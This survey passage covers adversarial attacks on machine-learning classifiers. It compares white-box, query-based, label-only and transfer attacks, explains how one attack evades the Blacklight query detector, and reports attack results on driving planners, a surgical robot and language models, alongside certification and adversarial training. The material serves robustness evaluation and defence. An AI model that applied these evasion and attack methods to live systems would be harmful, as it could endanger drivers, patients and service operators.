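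Carlini and colleagues gave rough figures for the gap in 2019. At a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converged within 100 or 1,000 steps, while it was not unusual for a black-box attack to need more than 100,000 queries.

### How rough a gradient can be

The attacker uses most of those queries to estimate the gradient more precisely than the attack may require. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) ran FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, but gave the attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the values and chose the other signs at random. The single step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

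The first-order expansion helps to explain this. On average, the changes with random signs cancel out, so the expected rise in the loss is

$$0.2 \times \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 = 0.01\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

FGSM would achieve the same result with the full gradient and a budget of 0.01, which is less than 3 levels out of 255. Undefended networks often fail at such small budgets, so an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can waste four fifths of it and still succeed. Against a robust network the attacker has much less to spare, so a poor estimate of the gradient should weaken the attack far more.

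To get a rough estimate cheaply, the attacker can change all the values at once. The attacker draws $n$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and measures the slope along each:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\sigma u_j) - L(x-\sigma u_j)}{2\sigma}\, u_j$$

Directions along which the loss rises steeply get a large weight, so the weighted average used as the estimate points roughly along the gradient. When the number of directions $n$ is much smaller than the number of values $d$, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/d}$. With 50 directions (100 queries) and 150,528 values, this is 0.018, so the loss rises only 1.8% as fast along the estimate as along the true gradient. The attack can still succeed over many steps, because the random errors partly cancel while the small component along the true gradient adds up.

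Ilyas and colleagues proved that this estimator, known as NES, is close to the best possible for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. But they pointed out that the gradient changes little from one step to the next (the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.9), so an attacker can use an old estimate as a good starting point for a new one. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so an attacker can treat each 4 × 4 block of pixels as a unit and estimate 9,408 values instead of 150,528.

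Using both facts made the attack fail less often and need fewer queries. Against Inception v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget, NES failed on 22.2% of images and needed 1,735 queries on average when it succeeded. The improved attack failed on 4.6% and needed 1,117 queries on average when it succeeded. On the images where NES had succeeded, the improved attack needed an average of 703.

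### Searching without slopes

Square Attack does without an estimate of the gradient altogether. It relies on a pattern that also appears in FGSM, that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually change nearly every value by the full ε, up or down. The attacker therefore only has to find a good arrangement of signs:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random choice of +ε or −ε in every colour.
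2. Pick a square at a random position and choose +ε or −ε at random for each colour inside it.
3. Send the altered image. Keep the change if it reduces the margin between the true class and the best wrong one, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with squares that gradually shrink, and stop as soon as the label is wrong.

Each try takes one query. On a 224 × 224 image, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide. Squares work well because convolutional networks process images with small square filters, and a solid square covers the most whole filters for the number of pixels it changes. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels instead, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339.

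The figure of 73 queries is for an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. One central-difference gradient takes about 4,000 times as many. The attack succeeded on essentially every image, and half of the successes took 11 queries or fewer. On VGG-16, another ordinary network, the median was a single query, so the random stripes alone were often enough. An ε of 0.05 is generous, though, at about three times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

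The 2023 survey *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* concludes that on neural networks, gradient-free search tends to work better when the budget is fixed, especially in the ℓ∞ norm, while estimating the gradient works better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change.

If the service returns only a label, the attacker can't tell whether a change has slightly reduced the margin. Label-only attacks therefore work at the decision boundary, where small changes do flip the label. Like the black-box attack that Ren and colleagues used on face recognition, they start from a mislabelled image and move it towards the original, stopping when the label is about to change back. Ten queries are enough to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The attacker then shifts the image sideways, keeps the shift if the label is still wrong, and moves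 closer again. Carlini and colleagues note that one such method, the Boundary Attack, often finds changes about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries than attacks that use the scores, so hiding the scores slows an attacker down without protecting the model.

### Borrowing another model's gradient

An attacker can avoid queries entirely by computing a white-box attack on a surrogate model and hoping that it transfers. How well this works depends largely on how similar the two networks' gradients are. If $g$ is the victim's gradient and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between it and the surrogate's, a short ℓ2 step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss by about

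$$c\,\epsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

A white-box attacker would get $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. With $c = 0.1$, the transfer attacker gets a tenth of that, which may be more than enough against an undefended network.

Plain PGD on one surrogate tends to exploit that network's peculiarities. Transfer methods are designed to find directions that many networks share, for example by carrying over part of each earlier gradient, resizing the image at random between steps, or attacking several surrogates at once. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a surrogate that is as similar to the victim as possible and trained on the same data. They also recommend looking for images that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence.

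That is sound advice for a tester, but it assumes a well-informed attacker. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that a popular way of evaluating transfer attacks relies on an assumption that violates the black-box setting, and proposes a framework in which the attacker has no prior knowledge of the victim. If the surrogate was trained on the same data as the victim, the attack's success rate is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who knows that data, but probably too high for one who doesn't.

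Hybrid attacks combine surrogates with queries. BASES attacks a weighted group of surrogates and adjusts the weights using the victim's outputs. TREMBA uses surrogates to train a network that generates perturbations from a short list of numbers, then searches for effective values of those numbers by querying the victim.

### The same networks with and without access

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran all of these types of attack on the same ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Even without seeing its weights, attackers fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 90% of images with the best transfer attack, 89.6% with TREMBA and 81.1% with BASES.

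The results were very different for networks trained on attacked images. The table shows success rates for a robust ResNet-50 and for Swin-L, a larger and more robust network:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Queries per image | Robust ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | The model itself | None while computing | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | Scores | Up to 1,000 | 16.05% | 8.65% |
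| SignFlip | Labels only | Up to 1,000 | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | Scores and ordinary surrogates | About 4,000 | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | Scores and ordinary surrogates | About 20 | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| Ten transfer attacks | One ordinary surrogate | None while computing | Under 3% | Under 1.2% |

On the robust ResNet-50, the attack with full access succeeded nearly three times as often as the best black-box attack and more than ten times as often as any attack that used surrogates. This fits the idea that attackers have little budget to waste against robust networks.

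The comparison somewhat favours the white-box attacker. AutoAttack includes Square Attack with 5,000 queries, so it was very unlikely to do worse than Square Attack alone with 1,000. Part of the gap between them comes from the extra queries rather than from gradients. The hybrid attacks gained little from more queries, however. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled these attacks' computing budgets, TREMBA's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 rose only to 5.24%, and that of BASES did not rise.

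A better choice of surrogate helped more. All the surrogates in the table had ordinary training. Adding a robust network to BASES's group of surrogates raised its success rate against Swin-L from 1.26% to 12.55% of images. A transfer attack called GHOST rose from 0.53% to 8.16% when it used a robust surrogate. Djilani and colleagues measured the angles between the networks' gradients and found that robust networks' gradients align better with each other than with those of ordinary networks. Each published robust network can therefore also serve as a better surrogate for attacking other robust networks. But the attacker has to guess how the owner trained the victim, because robust surrogates lowered success rates against the ordinary ResNet-50 by 35 percentage points on average.

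Even the improved BASES attack succeeded less than half as often as AutoAttack on Swin-L, so the white-box score in these experiments was a safe estimate of the worst the black-box attackers could do.

AutoAttack results were less reliable for ranking the networks by their resistance to transfer attacks. One network in the study, ranked second on RobustBench for ImageNet, combines a robust network with an ordinary one and did very well under AutoAttack. Yet several transfer attacks succeeded more often against it than against the robust ResNet-50, which ranked eighteenth, probably because the ordinary half resembles the attackers' surrogates. The differences were small (2.03% versus 1.68% for one attack), but an owner who worries mainly about transfer attacks should test the network against them directly.

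### Rate limits and query detectors

Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day. Estimating one gradient by central differences for a 224 × 224 image would take 301 days. Square Attack, at 73 queries per image, could fool an undefended ResNet-50 on about 13 images a day, and an attacker with ten accounts could fool it on ten times as many. A rate limit stops the methods that need the most queries, but it is a poor substitute for a robust network.

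Another approach is to look for the attack in the stream of queries. Most query attacks send long series of images that differ only slightly from each other, and ordinary users seldom do. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes three detectors that use a record of past queries:

- One converts each image into a compact code and checks whether an account's queries have similar codes.
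- Blacklight computes a set of hashes for each image, which act as fingerprints, and looks for queries whose fingerprints match.
- Boundary detection flags accounts that send many images for which the two most likely classes have almost the same probability.

All three detectors have weaknesses. Stills from a security camera look nearly identical, so detectors based on similarity may flag a harmless customer who submits them. Boundary detection doesn't depend on similarity, but an attacker whose queries have reached the boundary is probably close to succeeding already.

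Attackers can also adapt to evade detection. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested label-only attacks against Blacklight with its official ImageNet settings. Blacklight detected one competing attack in 95% of runs and the others in 100%. It never detected a version of DPAttack, the paper's own attack, that randomly varied its queries so that their fingerprints no longer matched. The other attacks included no measures to evade detection, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how Blacklight would perform against attackers who know about it.

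An offline white-box attacker sends only the finished image, so there is no series of queries to detect. The attacker can also check the image on their copy of the model before sending it, and keep changing it until the wrong class scores clearly higher than the others, so that the image isn't suspiciously close to the decision boundary. A transfer attacker also sends only finished images but can't check them first. At a success rate of 3%, they would have to submit about 33 images for each one that worked, and the failures might attract attention.

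Query limits and detectors therefore widen the gap between white-box and black-box access. They also make black-box scores hard to generalise, since a success rate measured at 1,000 queries may greatly overestimate an attacker's success against a service that blocks users after 50 queries, and underestimate it against one that never blocks anyone.

### Inputs that change in jumps

The gradient is most valuable for images, where the attacker makes tiny changes to a huge number of values. Carlini and colleagues consider audio the closest to images in this respect and language very different, because text is made of separate words, which an attacker can't adjust slightly the way they can a pixel's brightness.

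Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the loss does have a gradient with respect to those numbers. If the attacker replaces a word with embedding $e_a$ by one with embedding $e_b$, the first-order prediction for the change in the loss is

$$\nabla_e L \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

The error in this prediction grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a jump ten times as long has about a hundred times the error. PGD can take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one, but a word substitution has to cover the whole distance at once because the points in between don't correspond to any word.

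Tabular data raises the same problem. Suppose a bank's loan model adds

$$5 \times \max(0,\; h + c - 1.5)$$

to an applicant's score, where $h$ is 1 for homeowners and $c$ is 1 for existing customers. For a homeowner who is not a customer, the bracket is max(0, −0.5), or zero, and it stays zero if $c$ rises slightly. The gradient with respect to $c$ is therefore zero, and a gradient attack sees no reason to change it. But setting $c$ to 1 raises the score by 2.5. Anyone who simply tries the change will discover this, with or without the weights.

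Trying every change is often feasible because tables tend to be small. If a model takes 20 yes-or-no entries, there are 20 ways to change one and 190 ways to change two, for a total of 210 queries. An offline attacker with the model can test all 1,048,576 combinations, which takes three and a half minutes at 5,000 passes per second and determines exactly whether an adversarial row exists. The white-box attacker's advantage here comes from unlimited passes, not from the gradient.

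Some tabular models have no useful gradient. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds 30,000, and its output changes only when the result of a test changes. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* points out that estimating gradients makes no sense for such models, while gradient-free search still works. An attacker who has the tree can read a threshold directly, while one who can only query it can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, which takes 17 queries to locate one threshold to the nearest unit between 0 and 100,000.

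He et al. describe other ways in which tables differ from images. A row may mix numbers, categories and missing values, its entries often depend on each other, and a person reading it can easily notice an odd entry. They therefore judge attacks partly by how few entries change and how well the altered row fits the rest of the data. Their benchmark runs five attacks on four models and eleven datasets. It assumes that white-box access is superior and includes only white-box attacks, so it can't measure how much the gradient helps an attacker on tabular data.

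*Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) adapted gradient estimation to word substitutions, but concluded that simple heuristics are enough to attack text models. This makes sense for short texts, because if each word in a 20-word review has 50 acceptable replacements, there are only 1,000 single substitutions to try. The conclusion covers only searches that don't use the model's internals, so an exact gradient might still have helped, particularly when an attack has to change several words at once.

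The advantage of having a gradient is harder to judge for large language models. Their vocabularies can contain 100,000 or more tokens (words or pieces of words), so trying every replacement at every position in a long text would take millions of passes through the model. A gradient helps the attacker choose which replacements to try, but the attacker still has to run the model on them because the gradient gives only a rough estimate of their effects. Attackers without the weights can rephrase an entire request and see how the model responds, and a gradient helps little with changes that large.

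The attack algorithms are also still improving quickly. The attacks that AI agents devised in *Claudini* suggest that earlier white-box methods made poor use of their access to the model. If a black-box attack beats one of those older methods, that may reflect the quality of the algorithms more than the value of having the weights.

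## Comparing with attackers who are short of time

An attacker who wants to get one photograph past a filter can work on it overnight, discard every version that fails on their own copy of the model, and submit one that works. An attacker interfering with a live camera may also have the exact weights, but may have only milliseconds for each frame, a single attempt at it, and no knowledge of what the camera will record next. Researchers have mostly studied these limits separately, so we can estimate roughly how much each one weakens an attack.

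### Milliseconds per image

A deadline mainly limits the number of steps. PGD has to take its steps one after another, because each gradient depends on where the last step ended. Extra graphics cards let an attacker run more restarts at once, but they don't fit more steps into the same few milliseconds.

Guesmi and colleagues therefore moved part of the work to before the image arrives. Their method, ROOM, is a targeted white-box attack that works as follows:

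1. Take a set of images from one class and attack each of them, always aiming for the same wrong class.
2. Measure how strongly each of the resulting perturbations correlates with the others, and keep the one with the highest total.
3. When a new image of the first class arrives, start PGD from that perturbation and stop at the deadline.

The head start works because perturbations that turn one given class into another tend to look alike. An attacker who doesn't know the classes in advance has to prepare a pattern for every pair of source and target classes, or 90 patterns for a ten-class problem.

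Guesmi and colleagues tested the method on ordinary networks, using a graphics card released in 2014:

| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Success rate | Frames per second with ROOM | Frames per second with ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 100% | 1,250 | No success at 1,250 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 60% | 200 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet | 0.025 | 60% | 16 | 0.625 |

An attack that processes 1,250 frames per second takes 0.8 milliseconds per image. An attack that processes 16 frames per second takes about 63 milliseconds per image, which is too slow to keep up with a camera that records 30 frames per second.

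Guesmi and colleagues report that ROOM reached the same success rates up to 12 times as fast as PGD and up to 5 times as fast as Carlini and Wagner's attack. They also give a figure of 90 times, and the CIFAR-10 frame rates in the table imply about 140. The highest figures are doubtful because, in another test in the same paper with the same budget, ordinary PGD fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 70% of images at 12 frames per second. Reaching 60% therefore can't have required slowing PGD to 1.4 frames per second. If 12 frames per second is correct for ordinary PGD, ROOM is at most about 17 times as fast on CIFAR-10.

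Counting steps instead of seconds avoids the question of how fast each program ran. The table shows the accuracy that remained on CIFAR-10 after a given number of PGD steps:

| Starting point | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 71.66% | 40.87% | 19% | 9.56% | 0% |
| Random noise | 62.1% | 32.28% | 15.2% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Prepared pattern | 48.81% | 26.53% | 13.1% | 6.74% | 0% |

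The prepared pattern helped at every step count up to four, but it saved less than one step. Accuracy was 48.81% after one step from the pattern, compared with 40.87% after two steps from the unaltered image. The benefit was larger on MNIST, where five steps from the pattern did about as well as ten from random noise. After 40 steps on MNIST, or 20 on the other two datasets, the starting point hardly mattered because every version of the attack succeeded on nearly every image.

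Preparation therefore helps most when an attacker has time for only a few steps. Against an undefended network, an attacker who can run about 20 steps gains little from more time, at least if any successful perturbation within the budget is enough.

### Choosing which inputs to attack

In Mladenovic and colleagues' version of the secretary problem, the attacker has enough time for each input but only $k$ attempts, and cannot see later inputs in advance. The attacker also lacks the victim's weights, so it uses a surrogate model's loss to judge how promising each input is.

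With a single position to fill, the classic strategy is to interview the first 37% of the candidates without hiring any of them, and then hire the first one who is better than all of those. For $k$ attacks, Mladenovic and colleagues propose a similar rule called Virtual+:

1. Let somewhat more than a third of the stream pass, and record the $k$ highest losses.
2. From then on, attack any input whose loss is at least as high as the lowest loss on the list, and replace that lowest entry with the new one.
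3. Stop after $k$ attacks.

Computer scientists judge such rules by their competitive ratio, which compares them with someone who sees the entire stream before choosing. If $V(S)$ is the total loss over a set $S$ of attacked inputs, a rule has competitive ratio $C$ when, for long streams in random order,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(S_{\text{online}})\big] \;\ge\; C\, V(S_{\text{best}})$$

Mladenovic and colleagues prove that Virtual+ achieves ratios of at least 0.427 for two attacks, 0.457 for three and 0.477 for four. For example, if the best two inputs in a stream have losses of 5 and 4, the inputs Virtual+ picks will have a total loss of at least 3.84 out of 9 on average. When the losses come from a surrogate, the guaranteed ratio shrinks to γ times its value, where γ is a lower limit on the chance that an input among the victim's $k$ highest losses is also among the surrogate's $k$ highest.

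In practice the rule did much better than these guarantees suggest. The researchers fed it the CIFAR-10 test images in 1,000 random orders, with $k$ = 1,000. The table gives the share of submitted images that fooled the victim:

| Victim and attack | Random choice | Virtual+ | Choice with the whole stream in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, FGSM | 59.2% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| Ordinary networks, PGD | 68.6% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
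| Adversarially trained network, FGSM | 32.5% | 91.7% | 97.2% |
| Adversarially trained network, PGD | 38.7% | 94.2% | 98.0% |

All three attackers crafted their attacks on a surrogate, so the columns differ only in which images they submitted. With FGSM on ordinary networks, choosing images well added 26 percentage points, and knowing which images were still to come added another 1.3.

The paper describes the chooser in the last column as ranking images by the victim's true loss, but the results don't fit that description. More than half of the 10,000 images fooled the ordinary networks, so almost all of the 1,000 with the highest true losses should have fooled them too. On MNIST, the PGD images picked by this supposedly optimal chooser fooled the victim only 49.6% of the time, compared with 67.9% for random choice. The figures would make sense if the chooser had the whole stream but ranked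 it by the surrogate's loss. If so, the comparison is more useful here, because the two choosers differ only in whether they had the whole stream before choosing.

Not seeing ahead was a bigger disadvantage when vulnerable inputs were rare. About 2% of FGSM images, roughly 210 out of 10,000, fooled an adversarially trained MNIST network. With 1,000 attempts, the chooser who saw the whole stream found 189 of them and Virtual+ found 127. Virtual+ lets about 37% of the stream go by before it attacks anything, which is enough to explain the difference.

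### Why FGSM sometimes beat PGD

PGD fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks more often than FGSM when the attacker chose images at random, but FGSM did better when the attacker used Virtual+ (85.2% versus 79.5%).

Virtual+ uses the surrogate's loss to predict which images will fool the victim. PGD keeps raising that loss until it is high for almost every image, including many whose perturbations exploit quirks of the surrogate and don't transfer. Mladenovic and colleagues found that many PGD attacks failed even on the images with the highest surrogate losses. FGSM takes only one step, so a high loss is a better sign that the image is easy to attack.

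An attacker with the victim's weights doesn't have this problem, because they can check each altered image before submitting it. They often don't need to wait for better inputs, either. If the network is undefended and there is time for enough PGD steps, nearly every input can be altered to fool it, so the attacker can take the first $k$. Being unable to see later inputs hurts a white-box attacker only if few inputs are vulnerable or some errors are worth much more than others.

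The random order also makes these experiments a poor model of video. Consecutive frames from a camera are nearly identical, so an attacker who misses one frame can usually try again a thirtieth of a second later.

### One perturbation for every frame

A universal perturbation requires no computation once the input arrives. To make one, the attacker averages the input gradient over a batch of training images, takes a small step, returns the perturbation to the allowed range, and repeats with other batches. The result may fit the training images too closely, so researchers should test it on new ones. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested universal perturbations that make object detectors report objects that aren't there, which overloads the software that tracks them. On 593 new frames from a car's camera, with a budget of 8/255, the tracker took 1.25 to 2.22 times as long,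 depending on the detector, but the whole system slowed down by only 11% to 24%.

This speed usually comes at the price of a weaker attack. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, measured the difference on four driving planners, which are networks that turn camera images into a path for the car. They altered only the front camera's image, by at most 8/255, and compared one precomputed perturbation with a separate 20-step PGD attack on each frame. A simulator scored the planned paths for safety, progress and comfort:

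| Planner | Fall in driving score, universal | Fall in driving score, per frame | Collision rate, no attack | Collision rate, universal | Collision rate, per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 41.88% | 57.84% | 0.87% | 34.74% | 44.29% |
| GTRS-DP | 75.60% | 73.77% | 14.72% | 44.71% | 54.05% |
| GTRS-Aug | 50.84% | 65.13% | 13.78% | 35.99% | 44.64% |
| GTRS-Dense | 28.05% | 46.62% | 11.12% | 15.24% | 37.27% |

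For three of the planners, the universal perturbation did 60% to 78% as much damage to the score as the per-frame attack. For GTRS-DP, it did slightly more damage than the per-frame attack, causing fewer collisions but sending the car off the road in 68.87% of scenes, compared with 51.71%.

The per-frame attacker could also have used the universal perturbation, so the search on each frame must have missed a better perturbation. PGD may have fallen short because it maximised a stand-in for dangerous driving rather than targeting the driving score itself. It may also have suffered because the researchers cut the number of paths GTRS-DP proposed during PGD from 100 to 4 to save memory. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that GTRS-DP may have a weakness common to many frames, which a universal perturbation can find more reliably. An attacker could combine the two approaches by starting PGD from the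 universal perturbation, much as ROOM starts from a prepared pattern.

Bouzidi and colleagues call the per-frame attack "online", but it took one to two seconds to compute each perturbation, which is far too long for a moving car. Their experiment therefore measures how much an attacker gains from seeing the frame when there is no realistic time limit.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, made a similar comparison on a real surgical robot in a laboratory. Three different networks controlled the robot as it removed foam from a soft model of tissue or stitched a wound in one. Each combination of network, task and attack got ten trials. These are the totals for attacks meant to disrupt the task:

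| Attack | Time per frame | Tasks completed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43 |
| Random noise | 0.1 ms | 40 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.1 ms | 17 |
| PGD on each frame | 84 ms to 4.8 s | 0 |
| Generator network | 4 to 18 ms | 0 |

The generator is a small network that the attacker trains in advance to produce a perturbation for each frame in a single forward pass. It was as disruptive as PGD and hundreds of times faster against the two larger networks. But part of its success may come from changing the image more, because Jin and colleagues replaced its fixed perturbation limit with a penalty that favours changes resembling a shift in lighting.

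PGD's result is also less impressive than it looks. The attack took at least three seconds per frame for two of the three networks, which visibly slowed the video, and this delay, rather than the altered pixels, may have caused some of the robot's failures. Nine students who watched recordings noticed something wrong after an average of 1.8 seconds with PGD, 5.2 seconds with the generator and 6.3 seconds with the universal perturbation.

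### When extra time matters

The benefit of extra time depends on the network. In Guesmi and colleagues' tests, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network failed on every image within 20 steps. Even Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network lost only a few more points of accuracy to much longer attacks.

Extra time matters much more when a network has masked gradients. At 5,000 passes per second, Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the k-winners-take-all network would take about 13 minutes per image, or 24,000 times the 33 milliseconds between a camera's frames. Such a defence could stop an attacker with a tight deadline and still be nearly useless against one who attacks stored photographs.

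Someone who attacks a live system can still spend months beforehand studying the model, finding the right loss and training a generator, but they lack time with the particular input. In the driving and surgery experiments, seeing each frame usually made the attack considerably stronger, although the generator shows that an attacker can do much of the work in advance. Working offline therefore helps an attacker most when the input is available early and the network resists quick attacks.

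### Getting the attack into a live system

An attacker can deliver a perturbed photograph by uploading the file. A live system takes its input from a camera, so a precomputed perturbation has no effect until the attacker gets it into the video. Gu and colleagues list ways to do this, including compromising the camera's driver software or image processor, tampering with the video link, and shining light into the sensor. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the video as it crosses a network on its way to the robot.

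Attackers with that much access may have easier options. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) assumed that the attacker had already broken into a small self-driving vehicle, and they ran several attacks on the vehicle's own computer. PGD, with 10 steps on every third frame, increased the processing time per frame by 3,360%, cut the frame rate by 68.5% and changed the steering value by 0.42 on average. Overwriting the network's output before it reached the motors changed the steering value by 0.72, added only 2.1% to the processing time and required no gradient.

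The steering result is weak evidence about PGD because the settings were poor. Ten steps of 0.01 can cover only a tenth of the budget of 1, so most of the perturbation was probably the random noise that PGD started from. The timing results are more informative, and suggest that an attacker who computes PGD on the victim's hardware may slow it enough to be noticed, whereas adding a precomputed perturbation takes almost no time.

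An attacker with no access to the video can put a pattern in front of the camera. Bouzidi and colleagues simulated a printed patch on a nearby vehicle and optimised it to work from different angles and distances. Across all their driving recordings, the patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.30% to 13.56%, while altering each frame's pixels directly raised it to 38.42%. On GTRS-DP, the patch raised the rate only from 9.34% to 10.68%. The two attacks also differed in how much they could change each pixel, with no limit inside the patch.

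Even an attack that reaches the network may not affect the vehicle. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its targets more than 70% of the time but could still fail to change how the car drove when the researchers included tracking, planning and control.

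## Reading the score and reporting it

Measured robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which counts only the images that no allowed change can make the model misclassify. A better attack can lower the score but can't raise it, as long as images that earlier attacks broke still count as misclassified.

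### Counting the survivors

Suppose a company tests a classifier on 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The classifier gets 940 right before any attack, 560 after attack A and 545 after attack B. It gets only 520 images right under both attacks.

The robust accuracy is 52%, because an attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image. Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting. If $s_a(x)$ is 1 when the model is still right about image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, the score is

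$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a}\; s_a(x_i)$$

A tester who reported only the better attack's result would publish 54.5%, a score that counts 25 images as robust even though attack A had broken them.

Real attacks also fail on different images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Across its CIFAR-10 experiments, the new attack succeeded in 455 cases where an older one failed, but the older one succeeded in 263 where the new one failed. A tester who ran only the stronger attack would have counted those 263 cases as robust.

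The choice of images adds some random error. For a score of $p$ on $n$ images, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 images, it would be about 1 point. The margin covers only the luck of the draw in choosing images. It doesn't allow for adversarial examples that both attacks missed, so "52% ± 3" is a misleading way to state the true robust accuracy, which could be far below 49%.

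### Proving a lower bound

Certified methods approach the true figure from below, by proving for particular images that no allowed change can alter the label.

One such method, bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel may take, such as 112 to 128. It computes the range of possible outputs for every unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute the ranges for the next layer, and so on through to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the true class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the method certifies the image.

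The ranges are often too wide. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input value that can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the classifier's margin is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The margin is always 0.1, but a program that treats the units as independent computes a range from −0.1 to 0.3, so it can't certify the image. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the method works best on networks trained to keep the ranges narrow.

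Randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* credits to Cohen and colleagues, changes the classifier instead. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Two similar images produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so a small change to the image can't shift the vote much. If the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

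$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 99%, the radius is 0.58, which is more than RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. With $p$ = 90%, it is only 0.32.

The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not to the network inside it. Since the defender estimates $p$ from a limited number of copies, the guarantee also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. It is of little use against ℓ∞ attacks, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, three times the larger radius above.

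If the company certifies 410 of its 1,000 images for the ℓ∞ budget, the true robust accuracy on this test set is between 41% and 52%. The gap comes from 110 images for which nobody has found an adversarial example or proved that none exists. To generalise to other CIFAR-10 images, the company should widen the range by the sampling margin at each end, to about 38% to 55%.

These numbers favor the company. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images are neither proven robust nor broken by the attack. But the network classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Networks that score much higher under attack usually have no useful proof of robustness.

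Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where available, but point out that a proof covers only the images someone has checked. For a new photograph, the owner has to run the certification again or rely on statistics.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up under repeated attack. It combines the attacker's problem with the trainer's:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

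For each batch of training images, the program attacks the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. It has to compute new attacks each time because every adjustment changes the network.

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner step and gave equal weight to the losses on altered and unaltered images. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this cut a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of the same size only reduced it to 86.2%, so the network had to be trained on changes in harmful directions.

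In their experiments, the trained network misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM images computed on the original, undefended network, a higher rate than for images computed with its own gradient. The white-box attack, which used that gradient, should have succeeded more often, so the gradient was probably already somewhat misleading.

One-step training encourages this because, for each image, the network trains only on the point where the single step ends. It can reduce its loss there either by becoming robust or by curving the loss surface so that the gradient leads to a harmless point. This probably explains why the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images classified over 90% of such images correctly but none of the PGD images.

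Researchers call this kind of sudden collapse during training "catastrophic overfitting", and it is still a problem for fast training methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Only a multi-step method that needs several times as much computation scored higher in the comparison.

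Training with PGD makes it harder for the network to resist the attack merely by having a misleading gradient, because PGD recomputes the gradient after each step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with the usual 10-step attack, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A network can still adapt to the attack used in training, so Carlini and colleagues advise against testing with that attack alone.

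### The best scores so far

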